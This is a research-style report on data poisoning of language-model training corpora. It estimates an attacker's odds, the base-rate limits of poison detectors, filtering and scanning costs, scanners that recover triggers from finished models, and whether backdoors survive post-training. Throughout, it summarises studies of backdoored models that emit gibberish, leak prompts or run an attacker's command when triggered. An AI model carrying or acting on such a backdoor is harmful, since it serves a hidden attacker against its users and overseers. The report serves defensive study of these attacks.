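The claim of Souly and colleagues holds exactly in the first row. If a developer has 15 trillion tokens of filtered web text and trains on a random 260 billion of them, a planted page that passed every filter has only a 1.7% chance of being in the training data. If the developer uses all 15 trillion, the chance is 100%, and the attacker needs about one fifty-eighth as many attempts. The attacker's odds stop improving once the developer uses all the available text, and the developers of the largest models may already be near that point.

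Looser filtering has a similar effect. If a developer relaxed the rules so that twice as many pages with comments passed, and later filters removed the same share of them as before, the inclusion probability in Graf and colleagues' test would double. An attacker would then need about 95,000 random attempts, instead of 190,000, to get 250 documents into the corpus.

Adding old crawls to a corpus does not help a new attacker, and newer crawls add less new text than their size suggests. Li and colleagues removed 78% of the documents as exact copies when they combined the crawls from 2013 to 2024 for the CuraWeb corpus. A page whose text has not changed since an earlier crawl cannot contain newly planted text.

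No study has measured the inclusion probability of the same planted text in corpora of different sizes, which a proper test of the claim would require. Existing measurements do show that the choice of filters matters, since Poison Fountain's text was about 500 times as likely to pass the C4 pipeline as the DCLM one. That difference is larger than the 58-fold gain from using all of the filtered text in the example above. A developer who enlarges a corpus and tightens its filters at the same time could therefore leave the attacker worse off.

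## How hard is it to find a few hundred documents among billions?

Finding a few hundred poisoned documents among billions is very hard for a detector that evaluates each document separately, unless the poisoned documents are stranger than almost everything else on the web. A defender has a better chance if the poisoned documents share a feature, such as a trigger, because the defender can then search for it.

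### The base-rate calculation

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 15 billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens each, a reasonable assumption for web text because Dolma 3's pool averages roughly 930. If 250 of those documents were poisoned, a detector with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about 248 of them along with 15 million clean documents, so only one flagged document in 60,600 would be poisoned.

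Bayes' rule gives the general relationship:

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the base rate (here one in 60 million), *R* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Better recall hardly helps, because even a detector that caught all 250 would still flag 15 million clean documents. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flagged document would need 250,000 hours. Developers could delete the flagged text unread, but they would not learn whether anyone had attacked the corpus.

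The table assumes 250 poisoned documents and 99% recall throughout. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the number of false positives must equal the number of poisoned documents found. In a corpus of *N* documents, this requires a false-positive rate of about 250/*N*, which is inversely proportional to the size of the corpus.

| Documents in the corpus | Clean documents flagged at a rate of 0.1% | Share of flagged documents that are poisoned | False-positive rate at which half the flags are right |
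|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 12,000 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 48,000 |
| 260 million | 260,000 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 1.05 million |
| 15 billion | 15 million | 1 in 60,600 | 1 in 60.6 million |
| 30 billion | 30 million | 1 in 121,000 | 1 in 121 million |

Computer security has a similar problem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he expected staff to ignore the alarms.

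Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits intrusion-detection systems more than the detection rate does. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more log entries, while the number of intrusions would probably not grow as fast. The base rate of poisoned documents in the 15-billion-document corpus is 1,200 times lower than the base rate in his example.

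### How far the threshold has to move

A false-positive rate of one in 60 million might not require a much better detector. Many detectors give each document a score and flag everything above a threshold. If the scores of clean documents follow a normal distribution, they thin out very quickly at the top, so a slightly higher threshold removes most of the false positives. Raising the threshold from 4.75 to 5.61 standard deviations above the average cuts the flagged share of clean documents from one in a million to one in 100 million.

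Suppose poisoned documents' scores in the example are also normally distributed, with the same spread as clean documents' scores but a higher average. The detector's recall of 99% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% then means that poisoned documents score 5.4 standard deviations higher on average than clean ones. The threshold that gives those rates is 3.09. If the defender raised it to 5.68, the detector would flag only about 99 clean documents and 99 poisoned ones.

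The defender would miss 60% of the poisoned documents, but would have about 200 documents to read instead of 15 million. Someone who read them would have a good chance of noticing a trigger that 99 of them shared, and could then find the remaining poisoned documents with an ordinary text search.

If its threshold were set so that half the documents it flagged were poisoned, the same detector would find about 180 of the 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 260 million, 99 in 15 billion and 85 in 30 billion. On these assumptions, the attacker's advantage grows with the size of the corpus, but slowly, because the required false-positive rate falls as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of documents, and the threshold has to rise only a little to achieve it.

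### Odd but innocent pages

This result assumes that the scores of clean documents follow a normal distribution even for the most extreme one in 60 million, and there is little reason to expect that of web text. The web contains many kinds of page, including price lists, badly scanned books, machine translations and server logs, so a test for strange text will give some clean pages very high scores.

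Suppose one ordinary document in 100,000 is as strange as the poisoned ones. A corpus of 15 billion documents then contains 150,000 such documents, or 600 for each of 250 poisoned ones. No threshold on this score can separate the two groups, and the number of equally strange ordinary documents grows in proportion to the corpus.

The scores might also thin out more gradually than a normal distribution. If the share of clean documents scoring above *x* falls as 1/*x*⁴, for example, the defender has to multiply the threshold by about 3.2 to reduce false positives a hundredfold. With a normal distribution, raising the threshold by only 18% reduces the false positive rate from one in a million to one in 100 million.

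Some strange pages look much like known poison. A detector for the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents might well flag the 550 pages of tarpit output that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl. That is more than twice the number of poisoned documents in the example.

A defender could run several detectors and flag only the documents that all of them flag. If three detectors each had 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 243 poisoned documents and only 15 clean ones. In practice the errors would overlap, because all three are likely to flag the same page of scrambled text. Combining detectors therefore helps most when they measure quite different things, such as the wording of a page and the history of the website that published it.

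### Detecting poison without identifying it

A defender might settle for detecting whether a corpus contains poison, which can be easier than finding the poisoned documents. Statisticians call this problem the detection of sparse mixtures. In *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) describe possible uses such as spotting covert radio signals or the early signs of a biological attack.

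The name "higher criticism" comes from the statistician John Tukey. In his story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. The lesson is to compare the number of high scores with the number expected by chance.

Donoho and Jin make this comparison at many thresholds and keep the largest discrepancy. For *n* documents, the statistic is

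HC = max √*n* × (observed share above the threshold − *α*) / √(*α*(1 − *α*)),

where *α* is the share of clean documents expected above that threshold. The defender doesn't need to know how many poisoned documents there are or how high they score.

Earlier studies by the statisticians Ingster and Jin had established how far the unusual scores must lie above the rest for any method to detect them. Donoho and Jin restate that minimum and show that higher criticism works whenever the shift exceeds it. When the number of unusual items *k* is below about the fourth root of *n*, the formula simplifies to

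minimum shift = √(2 ln *n*) − √(2 ln *k*)

standard deviations. The first term is roughly the highest score among *n* clean documents. The second is how far the highest of *k* poisoned documents is likely to lie above the poisoned average. Poison therefore becomes detectable at about the point where its most extreme document scores as high as the most extreme clean one.

For 250 poisoned documents among 15 billion, the formula gives a shift of 6.8 − 3.3, or about 3.5 standard deviations. For 250 among 260 million, a slightly different formula applies and gives 2.9. Both formulas are exact only as *n* grows without limit, and a real corpus would need a somewhat larger shift.

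If poisoning shifts scores by 4.5 standard deviations and the threshold is 6, about 15 of the 15 billion clean documents and about 17 of the 250 poisoned ones should score above the threshold. A defender who expects 15 and finds 32 has good evidence that something is wrong, because clean documents alone would produce that many less than once in a thousand times. But the defender can't tell from the scores which of the 32 are poisoned, and more than 230 poisoned documents fall below the threshold. To catch half of the poisoned documents and have half of the flagged documents be poisoned, the defender would need a shift of about 5.6.

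The number 15 is the weak point, because to calculate it the defender must know what share of clean documents score above the threshold, and that share is about one in a billion. If the defender's estimate is half the true share, clean documents alone account for almost all of the 32. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) extends the problem beyond the bell curve by allowing the ordinary and unusual scores to follow any two distributions, but the defender still has to know the distribution of the ordinary scores.

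An older crawl could serve as a reference, but the web changes between crawls for many reasons unrelated to poisoning. A new website template or a popular text generator could easily add 17 strange pages.

### Searching for what poisoned documents share

To install a backdoor, an attacker has to show the model the same association many times. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment began with different excerpts of ordinary text, but all contained the same trigger followed by gibberish. A defender can therefore look for rare strings that recur on unrelated websites, then examine the documents that contain them.

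Grouping documents in this way makes a weak signal much stronger. The average score of 250 independent documents has a standard deviation about 16 (√250) times smaller than that of a single score. If each poisoned document scores one standard deviation above normal, nobody could pick it out individually, but the group's average would be about 16 standard errors above normal. A defender who compared a billion strings could set the threshold at 6 standard errors and expect about one false alarm from chance.

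Besides chance, false alarms come from innocent strings that recur on unrelated sites, such as product codes, error messages, quotations and the names of obscure people. A string that occurs in one document in 60 million would appear about four times in a corpus of 260 million documents and 250 times in one of 15 billion. The larger corpus therefore contains many innocent strings that are exactly as common as the trigger.

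The number of strings that appear in a few hundred documents can be estimated from Zipf's law, the observation that the *r*-th most common word in a text occurs roughly 1/*r* as often as the most common one. If rare strings follow the same pattern, the number that appear in between 200 and 300 documents grows in proportion to the corpus. The attacker still needs only one such string, but a corpus of 15 billion documents would have about 58 times as many of them as one of 260 million.

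The defender can narrow the list by checking the text around each string. A trigger for gibberish precedes gibberish wherever it appears, whereas a person's name usually doesn't. But documents that share a harmless string also tend to resemble one another. Pages that contain a certain error message may all continue with a long, strange-looking log, so their scores are not independent, and the group's average can be high even if none of the pages is poisoned.

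An attacker may also choose a trigger that is common in ordinary text. Hu and colleagues note that such a trigger leaves little for filters based on known signatures or unusual text to detect. The poisoned documents would still link the trigger to the harmful behaviour, but the defender would have to search for that link among a much larger number of harmless documents containing the same words.

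Poison that promotes an opinion may have no fixed wording, so the defender would have to search for documents that make the same claim. But genuine customers also make such claims, for example that one car maker is better than another. Text alone may not show whether 5,000 favourable comments came from one person or from thousands.

### When the trigger never appears in the corpus

A search for a shared trigger fails if the trigger is not in the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to associate a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training corpus.

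The technique was meant to protect datasets. An owner adds specially made texts to a dataset before releasing it, and later gives the secret prompt to a company's model. If the model favours the secret response, the owner has evidence that the company trained on the dataset. The same technique could install a harmful backdoor.

The method relies on gradients, which describe how training on a text would change each of the model's parameters. Bouaziz and colleagues calculated the gradient for the secret prompt and response, then used an optimisation program to find other texts whose gradients pointed in a similar direction. Training on those texts would push the model towards the secret even though they don't contain it.

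The tests used models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 5 or 10 billion tokens. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, or fewer than 500,000 tokens for the largest model. That is similar to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The models' benchmark scores did not change significantly.

The researchers measured success by checking whether the words of the secret response were among the model's most likely predictions. A token chosen at random from the vocabulary of 49,136 has about a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20. For the largest model, the probability of getting the observed result by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵, which is overwhelming evidence that the model learned something from the poison. The effect was still weaker than the backdoors described earlier, because a response can be among the top 20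 predictions without the model writing it. Putting the secret directly into the training data worked better.

The attack also requires more of the attacker. Bouaziz and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the target model's tokenizer and architecture, and has a similar model for calculating gradients. Texts made with one size of model worked on the other sizes, but the researchers did not test different tokenizers or whether the number of texts needed stays constant as the corpus grows.

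A search for the trigger won't find indirect poison, but the poison in this experiment was not well hidden. The texts were mostly jumbled words, and an NVIDIA quality classifier rated every one of them as low quality. That is 100% recall, but without a false-positive rate, it is unclear how many clean documents the classifier would also reject. The researchers also inserted the texts repeatedly. In one test, the poison amounted to about 290 sequences but included at most 128 different texts, so deduplication might have removed more than half of it.

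### How detectors have performed in tests

Recent detectors range from almost perfect to useless, depending on the attack. None of the following tests used pretraining text with a realistic base rate of poisoned documents, and no published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

The best result comes from *TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for multimodal training data, such as images paired with text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, the filter averaged 98.4% recall, never falling below 90%, with an average false-positive rate of 5.4%. The best of the three rival filters averaged 46.9% recall, with a false-positive rate of 23.0%.

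A false-positive rate of 5.4% may be acceptable for a small dataset. In a corpus of 15 billion documents, a text detector with the same rates would flag 810 million clean documents and 246 poisoned ones, or one poisoned document in every 3.3 million flagged.

Filters that flag surprising text can miss nearly all the poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on three tasks, each with equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples. At a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the other two.

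The filter failed because the poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones. In one set of social media posts, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned examples and 233 for clean ones. A filter that flagged unusually predictable text would have done much better on those posts, but it would miss the gibberish poison used by Souly and colleagues, and a defender doesn't know in advance which kind of poison to expect.

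Filters for the later fine-tuning stage have had mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with 100 poisoned and 5,040 harmless examples. Most filter configurations found no poison, even though it made up 1.9% of the data, more than a million times its share in the 15-billion-document example. The poisoned examples resembled ordinary ones and contained nothing openly harmful.

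This test set is also too small to show whether a detector would work on a web-scale corpus. Even if a detector flagged none of the 5,040 harmless examples, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.06% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, it would flag nine million clean documents in a corpus of 15 billion. To establish a rate as low as one in 60 million, researchers would need to test about 180 million clean documents without a false alarm.

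*GradSentry* (2026) comes closer to real conditions in one respect, because it tests filters on clean data as well as the usual poisoned fine-tuning data. Its new gradient-based filter kept most of the clean examples, while two older methods wrongly flagged many more in several datasets. Some filters are evidently designed on the assumption that the data contains poison, which is a serious fault when almost every document is clean.

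Anthropic has called for defences that work at scale even when the number of poisoned documents stays constant. Researchers could test a detector under these conditions without training a model. They could plant 250 known poisoned documents in a copy of a public corpus such as FineWeb, run the detector on all of it, and report how many of the 250 it flagged and how many documents it flagged in total. Almost all of the corpus is clean, so the total would give a good estimate of the false-positive rate even if the corpus already contained a few hundred unknown poisoned documents.

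## Can the defender keep up without finding every poisoned document?

A developer can stop a simple backdoor without finding every poisoned document if a filter removes most of them before training. The developer can discard flagged documents without reading them, and scanning a corpus costs little compared with training a large model on it. The main weakness is the filter's recall, because a filter that catches one kind of poison can miss almost all of another.

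### Discarding flagged documents

The detector in the earlier base-rate calculation flagged 15 million clean documents, far too many to review. But a developer who deletes them all unread loses only 0.1% of the corpus, which is the detector's false-positive rate. If the corpus were twice as large, the detector would flag twice as many clean documents, but the loss would still be 0.1%.

Low precision is therefore a problem for a developer who investigates flagged documents, but it hardly matters to one who discards them. The same is true of harmless pages that look as strange as the poison. If one document in 100,000 looks that strange, deleting them all removes 0.001% of the corpus. Developers already discard far more for other reasons. About two thirds of the cleaned web documents in Dolma 3 never reached the training mixture.

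In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) discarded much more than 0.1%. They wanted models that knew little about biology relevant to weapons, so they deleted every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. In tests, only 44% to 58% of the flagged documents were about the unwanted topics. Even so, the average score on four general benchmarks fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%.

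Removing so much data may harm a model more than the benchmarks show. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text to keep the amount of training equal, and they warn that the removal could affect a model in ways that benchmarks miss. A detector for strange text would also delete more scanned books and server logs than news articles, so an overall loss of 0.1% could be much larger for some subjects.

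### How much poison a filter has to remove

In the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents installed the backdoor and 100 did not. Cutting 250 documents to 100 takes a recall of 60%. More generally, if *k* poisoned documents reach the filter and the model can tolerate *m* of them, the filter needs a recall of

*R* = 1 − *m*/*k*.

An attacker can respond by planting more poisoned documents. If the model tolerates 100 of them, the filter must catch 80% of 500, 96% of 2,500 and 99.6% of 25,000.

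For 250 poisoned documents to get past a filter with recall *R*, 250/(1 − *R*) must reach it. That is 625 documents at 60% recall and 25,000 at 99%. The filter multiplies the attacker's work by 1/(1 − *R*), whatever the size of the corpus. In the comment attack that Graf and colleagues simulated, 99% recall would raise the number of comments needed from about 6,300 to 630,000, before accounting for any that moderators delete.

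A careful developer would aim for more than 60% recall, because leaving 100 poisoned documents allows almost no margin with the larger models. If the filter catches each document independently, 60% recall also leaves more than 100 of the 250 about half the time. The developer needs about 65% recall to be 95% sure of leaving no more than 100.

In practice, one attacker's documents resemble one another, so a filter is likely to catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An average recall of 60% across many attacks might mean that the filter stops six attackers in ten and misses the other four.

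Discarding also works with a less accurate detector than searching does. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the average score of poisoned documents must be than that of clean ones, using the same bell-curve assumption as the previous section.

| Share of clean documents discarded | Shift needed for 60% recall | Shift needed for 96% recall | Shift needed for 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
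| 0.1% | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

As the corpus grows, these numbers stay the same, but a developer who wants half the flags to be correct has to keep raising the threshold.

Filtering works less well against poison that shifts opinions, because there is no clear threshold below which such poison stops working. In Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, a poison rate of 0.1% moved the preference for the favoured company by 19.0 percentage points, and a rate of 0.001% moved it by 11.2. A filter that removed 99% of the poison would have left more than half the effect. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the shifts to 2.6 and 2.3 points.

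### What scanning costs compared with training

Training a model with *P* parameters on *N* tokens takes about 6*PN* arithmetic operations. For each parameter and token, the software uses about two operations to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A scanner with *p* parameters only has to read the text once, which takes about 2*pN* operations. The cost of scanning relative to training is therefore

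2*pN* / 6*PN* = *p*/3*P*.

The number of tokens cancels out if the scanner reads the same text that the model trains on. If it reads a larger pool, the developer multiplies the result by the ratio of the pool's size to the training set's. The table assumes a scanner with one billion parameters. For large models that use only some of their parameters on each token, *P* counts only those parameters.

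| Model in training | Scanning only the training set | Scanning a pool 1.6 times as large, as in Dolma 3 | Scanning a raw pool 63 times as large, as in DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 2.6% | 4.0% | 162% |
| 32 billion parameters | 1.0% | 1.6% | 66% |
| 500 billion active parameters | 0.07% | 0.10% | 4.2% |

It makes sense to run the scanner last, after cheaper filters have removed most of the crawl. Scanning the raw pool would cost more than training the smallest model in the table.

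The compute needed for scanning still grows in proportion to the corpus. Reading 15 trillion tokens with this scanner takes about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly what O'Brien and colleagues used to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model. But a developer who doubles the corpus usually enlarges the model too. If both double, scanning takes twice as much compute and training takes four times as much, so the ratio of scanning compute to training compute halves. The ratio stays the same if only the corpus grows, or if the scanner has to grow along with the model.

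Reported compute use is consistent with this arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues also built a two-stage filter, in which a small classifier checked only the documents flagged by the list of terms. The filter used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. Of that, 0.58 percentage points went to preparing the classifier, which doesn't take more compute as the corpus grows, and 0.25 went to running it. Running it on every document would have used about 2.9%, assuming the unflagged documents were as long as the flagged ones.

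Training can also take more than six operations per parameter per token. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32, mainly because they repeated part of the calculation to save memory. At that figure, the one-billion-parameter scanner would use 1.8% as much compute as training a 13-billion-parameter model, rather than 2.6%.

FineWeb-Edu is a larger example. Its developers spent 6,000 processor-hours rating 15 trillion tokens. If each processor sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for such hardware, the rating took about 9 × 10²¹ operations. That is 0.7% of the computation needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model on the same text, and 0.02% of the computation needed for a model with 500 billion active parameters.

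Both teams knew what they were looking for. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, started with 24,453 scientific papers on the topics they wanted to remove. A developer facing an unknown attack has no such examples, so although these costs show that scanning is affordable, they don't show that it would work.

### Defences that need no search

A developer can also reduce the amount of untrusted text in the corpus without testing any document for poison. The table shows estimates of how much data a developer would lose by using each of four such defences. The estimates are based on the make-up of existing crawls and corpora, not on trials of the defences.

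| Defence | Text lost | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Using only sources other than Common Crawl | 76% of tokens | Common Crawl's share of Olmo 3's main training mixture |
| Keeping at most ten pages from each domain | At least 84% of pages | August 2026 crawl, with 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains |
| Keeping only pages that appear in two crawls | At least 47% of pages | Overlap between the October and December 2025 crawls |
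| Dropping every page that has comments | 3.4% of pages | Sample from the December 2025 crawl |

Relying only on trusted sources excludes a great deal of text and doesn't remove the risk, since outsiders can edit Wikipedia and upload code to public repositories. Graf and colleagues suggest the milder step of giving less weight to pages that accept text from people without an account.

With a limit of ten pages per domain, an attacker who owns websites would need at least 25 of them to supply 250 documents. The limit would do little against someone who posts comments, because the comments are already spread over many sites. Applying the limit only to domains new to the archive would discard much less text and still restrict an attacker who registers new sites.

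Comparing successive crawls of the same page gives moderators time to remove poisoned text. Graf and colleagues propose doing this and treating pages with new comments as higher risk. The developer could then drop only the new comments, which would cost far less than the table suggests. Waiting can be effective on a well-kept site. For example, a one-day delay would cut vandalism in a Wikipedia snapshot to an estimated fifth of its level without the delay. Waiting doesn't help on neglected sites or sites the attacker owns, because nobody removes the text.

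Handling comments separately looks like the best tradeoff. A developer could strip comments before extracting the text, which would lose less than the 3.4% in the table because the articles would remain. Graf and colleagues found WordPress, a common system for running websites, on 85.2% of pages with comments, so rules for WordPress alone would cover most of them. An attacker who chose pages at random would then need nearly seven times as many attempts.

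Developers who want to keep comments could filter them separately from the page, so that a bad comment no longer passes the filter just because it appears under a good article. Forums are harder because they consist entirely of users' posts, and excluding them would remove material that developers want.

### Searching the trained model

A defender can also look for the backdoor in the finished model. The computation this takes depends on the size of the model and the number of tests, but not on the size of the corpus. Having the model generate 10 million tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, would take less than a four-millionth of the computation needed to train the same model on 15 trillion tokens.

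Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they built at Microsoft for this purpose. It uses the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, each with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples at this point, including the trigger.
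2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs.
3. It places each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without them. If one candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

The score for a candidate *x* in the third step is

*L*(*x*) = average over prompts of (*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*),

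where a low score is suspicious and *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are weights. *A* measures how strongly the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate string inside the model. *H* measures how unpredictable the output is, and *D* how probable the model's normal answer remains. A trigger should lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt, becomes nearly certain what to write, and abandons its usual answer.

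Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply to the trigger and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of about 20%. That rate would make a scanner useless for checking billions of documents, though a developer checking one model can tolerate it. The scanner also returns a candidate trigger, which the developer can test directly.

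The results may not apply to poisoned web pages. All the tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and they acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning. A model would probably memorize a few hundred poisoned documents among billions less strongly than it memorizes fine-tuning data. The markers used in the first step also tend to elicit text formatted as a chat, and a poisoned web page need not be in that format.

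The trigger in Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor makes the output less predictable, so *H* would rise and count against the true trigger. The last step would also need to change, because it detects fixed replies by how similar the answers are to one another, and random gibberish differs every time.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot scan a model they can only reach over the internet. The company recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make a partial reconstruction of the trigger useless.

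Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to recover than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that triggers it. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

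The trading firm Jane Street hid backdoors in three very large language models and challenged the public to find them. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* identifies each model as a version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and describes cracking some of the backdoors by examining the models' internals after prompting had failed. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard did not find the official triggers. One of them was a starting position in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid.

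Contestants knew that each model had a backdoor, but a developer normally doesn't know whether there is one. According to tushard, Jane Street also reported strange behaviour that it had not planted, including unexpected German text from one model. Odd behaviour in a large model is therefore weak evidence of poisoning, and so are odd pages in a large corpus.

A defender who knows the trigger has more options. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language-switching backdoors in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, and found features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Switching off certain features suppressed the backdoor, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so finding the right ones took further tests.

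### Does it help that the attacker moves first?

The defender has an advantage because the attacker must commit first, which is why Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". A developer can scan a saved page with a detector built after the attacker wrote the page.

The defender's advantage is smaller if the attacker knows the filters in advance. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run publicly released filtering tools while preparing text, which suggests developers should keep their poison detectors private. The advantage also applies to only one corpus at a time, because an attacker can study a finished model and publish different text before the next crawl.

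Timing matters even more for how much work a remedy takes. Before training, the defender can remove a poisoned document and lose only that document. Graf and colleagues point out that fixing the problem later may require retraining the model from scratch, which for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model would mean repeating about 47 days of work.

The scanning costs given earlier determine how often a scan must prevent a retraining to break even. If a scan costs 0.07% of a training run, it must prevent one retraining in every 1,500 runs. For a 13-billion-parameter model, where the scan costs 2.6%, it must prevent one in 39. These figures count only computing, not delays or harm to users from an undetected backdoor.

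A developer who finds the poison late might not have to repeat the whole run. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through training, the model has seen 100 of them after 40% of the run. The developer could go back to a copy saved at that point, remove the remaining poison and repeat the last 60%. With 2,500 documents, the model reaches 100 after 4% of the run, so the developer would have to repeat the other 96%. Either way, the developer has to find most of the poisoned documents first, which is much easier once the trigger is known.

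Further training on clean text is cheaper but less certain to remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoors weakened at different rates depending on how the poison had been mixed into the data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to tell whether the training has gone on long enough.

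A company that runs its model on its own servers can also block a known trigger in users' requests, though it would have to block variations of it too. The developer doesn't have this option for copies people have downloaded, because it cannot recall or repair them.

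## How feasible is such an attack on a real frontier model?

Poisoning a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) through the open web looks possible for a patient attacker with a simple aim, but nobody has publicly demonstrated such an attack from start to finish. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments fall short of this because they never tested whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a finished assistant. Sceptics add that attackers have poor access to training data, get almost no feedback and have easier ways to influence a chatbot.

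### Was access always the real limit?

Anthropic itself raises this objection, since an attacker with one guaranteed page could simply make it longer.

This is mostly right for an attacker with guaranteed access, but common filtering rules discard pages of more than 100,000 words. The 250 documents in the main experiment contain about 420,000 tokens, which would be roughly 300,000 words of English. Nobody has tested whether a model learns as much from one very long page as from 250 documents.

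Whether an attack needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus matters much more to an attacker who has to insert each document separately. At a fixed rate of 0.1%, poisoning a 15-trillion-token corpus would take 15 billion tokens, or about 300 million comments of 50 tokens each. The December 2025 crawl had only about 73 million pages with comments. If the attack takes 420,000 tokens instead, 8,400 surviving comments would be enough.

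*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) argued that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of a corpus. It multiplied the 6.5% of Wikipedia that an attacker might alter by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of one training set, which gave about 0.27%. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so even an attacker who altered every article would control less than 0.1% of the documents. Wikipedia's shrinking share doesn't affect an attacker who needs only 250 articles.

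Because the number of poisoned documents needed does not grow with the corpus, people without privileged access can attempt an attack that they could not attempt if they had to poison a fixed share of it. This does not make any single attempt more likely to succeed.

### Does post-training remove the effect?

Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test whether poison from pretraining survives in a finished chatbot. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of good answers and trained them to prefer better answers to worse ones. The results varied with the attacker's goal:

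- Gibberish after a trigger survived, and appeared in up to 100% of responses to triggered prompts.
- Repeating a private prompt after a trigger also survived. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it leaked more text than a handwritten attack did on clean models.
- A preference for a product or a false fact survived without any trigger.
- Complying with harmful requests after a trigger did not measurably survive.

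The last result doesn't prove that safety training removes such a backdoor. The trigger still changed the models' output, often making it incoherent, and the researchers suspect that their models were too weak to learn the intended behaviour.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack at lower poison rates. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001% of tokens, or about one million poisoned tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or about 100,000. Souly and colleagues used 420,000 poisoned tokens, which is between the two, so it is unclear whether their backdoor would have survived the same post-training.

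Hu and colleagues tracked their agent backdoor through three stages of clean post-training: fine-tuning on examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practised tasks and software rewarded correct results. The table shows how often the attacker's command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, with 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned.

| Model and trigger | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
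|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, ordinary file path | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion, ordinary file path | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion, ordinary file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4 billion, rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The backdoor mostly became visible after fine-tuning had taught the models to act as agents, and the later stages removed little of it. Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it would be with one, where the largest model ran the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% of the time with the rare string.

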